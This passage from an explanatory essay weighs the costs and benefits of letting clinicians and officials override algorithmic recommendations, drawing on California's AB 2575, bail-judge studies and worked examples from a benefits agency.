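| University of California | About $30 million a year (May) | Auditing and tracking every clinical system, and getting data about it from vendors |
| Department of Public Health | Unknown (May); $1.8–3.6 million a year (July) | Regulations and inspections of health facilities |
| Labor Commissioner | Over $300,000 a year (May); $3–7 million a year (July) | Mostly staff to handle retaliation complaints |
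| Department of Justice | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year (May) | Lawsuits against violators |
| Courts | Unknown; about $1,000 for each hour a courtroom operates (May) | Additional cases |

These are rough forecasts by the bodies that would have had to do the work. The Labor Commissioner's estimate grew about tenfold or more in eleven weeks. The largest item, the university's $30 million, comes mainly from the duty to collect detailed information about each system and has little to do with overriding. Protecting health workers across California against retaliation, without the bill's other requirements, would probably have cost the state a few million dollars a year.

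The hospitals were more worried about lost savings. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a coalition letter of 8 July, cites an economic analysis estimating that wider use of AI could cut American health spending by 5–10%, or $200–360 billion a year, without harming care. It also cites a review of 92 studies that found faster reading of scans and better cancer detection. The coalition argued that the bill would delay such tools while federal cuts were taking billions from California's health care, and that the fixed cost of compliance would hurt small hospitals serving poor patients most.

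Supporters replied that the bill did not ban any tool or release anyone from normal duties. Its author, Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly that nurses "must still follow the standard of care". Carmen Comsti of the nurses' association said that nurses often do not know what information a tool uses, so they cannot check its results.

The efficiency objection to overrides is weak. The savings of 5–10% are a projection for the whole health system, and the letter includes a warning that many findings in the review come from single hospitals. According to the letter, clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". If that is true, a right to override would change little and could hardly eliminate the savings. If it would change a great deal, clinicians must be following outputs they would otherwise reject, and some of the savings may come from withholding care that patients needed.

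The objection about paperwork is stronger. A physician at Highland Hospital in Oakland, who supported the bill's aims, told Capitol Weekly that treating low-risk and high-risk tools alike could create more administrative work than hospitals can manage. Legislators could reduce this burden by requiring vendors to publish the information once, instead of making every hospital obtain it separately.

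### Ways to lower the cost

Requiring staff to state their grounds can discourage weak overrides. Recording a reason takes only a minute, or about 17 hours for 1,000 decisions if staff also give reasons for agreeing. But a list of grounds is not enough. The bail judges were instructed not to decide on a defendant's residence alone, yet the weaker judges still gave it too much weight. In Virginia, judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines. A recommendation for an alternative punishment only widened the permitted range, so a judge who ignored it and imposed an ordinary prison sentence did not have to explain why. Someone has to read at least a sample of the reasons, and the requirement has to cover the decisions that do the most damage.

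The grounds for an override should also cover mistakes in both directions. In the bail city, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. If a benefits agency lists only signs of fraud as grounds, its overrides will probably be just as one-sided.

Reviewing a sample saves the most time. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals and 700 are grants. If staff review every refusal but only one grant in ten, at six minutes each, they need 37 hours instead of 100. The agency can use the sample to check whether the program has begun to approve bad claims, and then correct it. Sampling refusals would be much more dangerous, because nobody would notice if a family outside the sample was wrongly refused.

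Limited adjustment is less useful than it sounds, because letting officials change a payment by only half halves the good done by right overrides as well as the harm done by wrong ones. The threshold and the review time stay the same. Office B's gain from overriding would fall from €3,000 to €1,500, while its review would still cost €4,000. Limits make sense where overrides do more harm than good, as with the merchants' established products. Restricting only the officials who override badly would be hard, because Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify such judges even with an average of 610 cases for each judge.

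Feedback addresses the cause of the problem. Replacing one wrong override with a right one is worth R + W, or €1,000 in the heating example. If regular discussion of past cases raised Office B's right overrides from 15 to 20 out of 60, the gain would be €5,000, enough to pay for 125 hours of meetings. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm matter, such as a defendant's finances when they set bail. The improvement in the veterans' clinics after staff received feedback suggests this kind of teaching can work, although nobody there was overriding an algorithm.

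Public scrutiny and official recommendations can both change what people do without improving their judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because it protected the judge from blame.

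Expiry dates limit the damage from wrong overrides with continuing effects. A wrong decision to pay a family €50 a month costs €600 over a year, but only €150 if it lapses after three months and the official notices the mistake when considering renewal. Checking a right decision three more times during the year takes 18 minutes, or €12. On these figures, an expiry date saves money if more than about 3% of such overrides are wrong. The system should remind the official well before the date, so that a family doesn't lose its payments because the override lapsed while she was on holiday.

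An agency that has the resources for only some of these measures should probably start by sampling grants, which frees time immediately, and spend part of that time on feedback. Stated grounds take few enough resources to add in any case. No direct evidence shows which combination works best.

### Benefits that the sum leaves out

The break-even rule counts only the cases that staff decide this year. It leaves out the skill an official keeps by reading 1,000 files, which her agency will need if the program fails, the law changes, or someone has to check a new version. An accountant who sees that Office B's reviews lose €1,000 a year might recommend ending them. If the program then broke down for a month, the agency could need far more than €1,000 to train people who had never decided a case.

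The value of the power to refuse is even harder to estimate. In most years it may achieve nothing, because nobody gives an instruction that officials ought to resist. In the Dutch childcare affair, officials could have spared thousands of families from ruin by using the discretion they had. Nobody could have predicted that benefit from a log of ordinary overrides. An agency can reasonably decide that this protection is not worth having for parking fines, but it should make that decision openly, not by default because its calculations left the benefit out.
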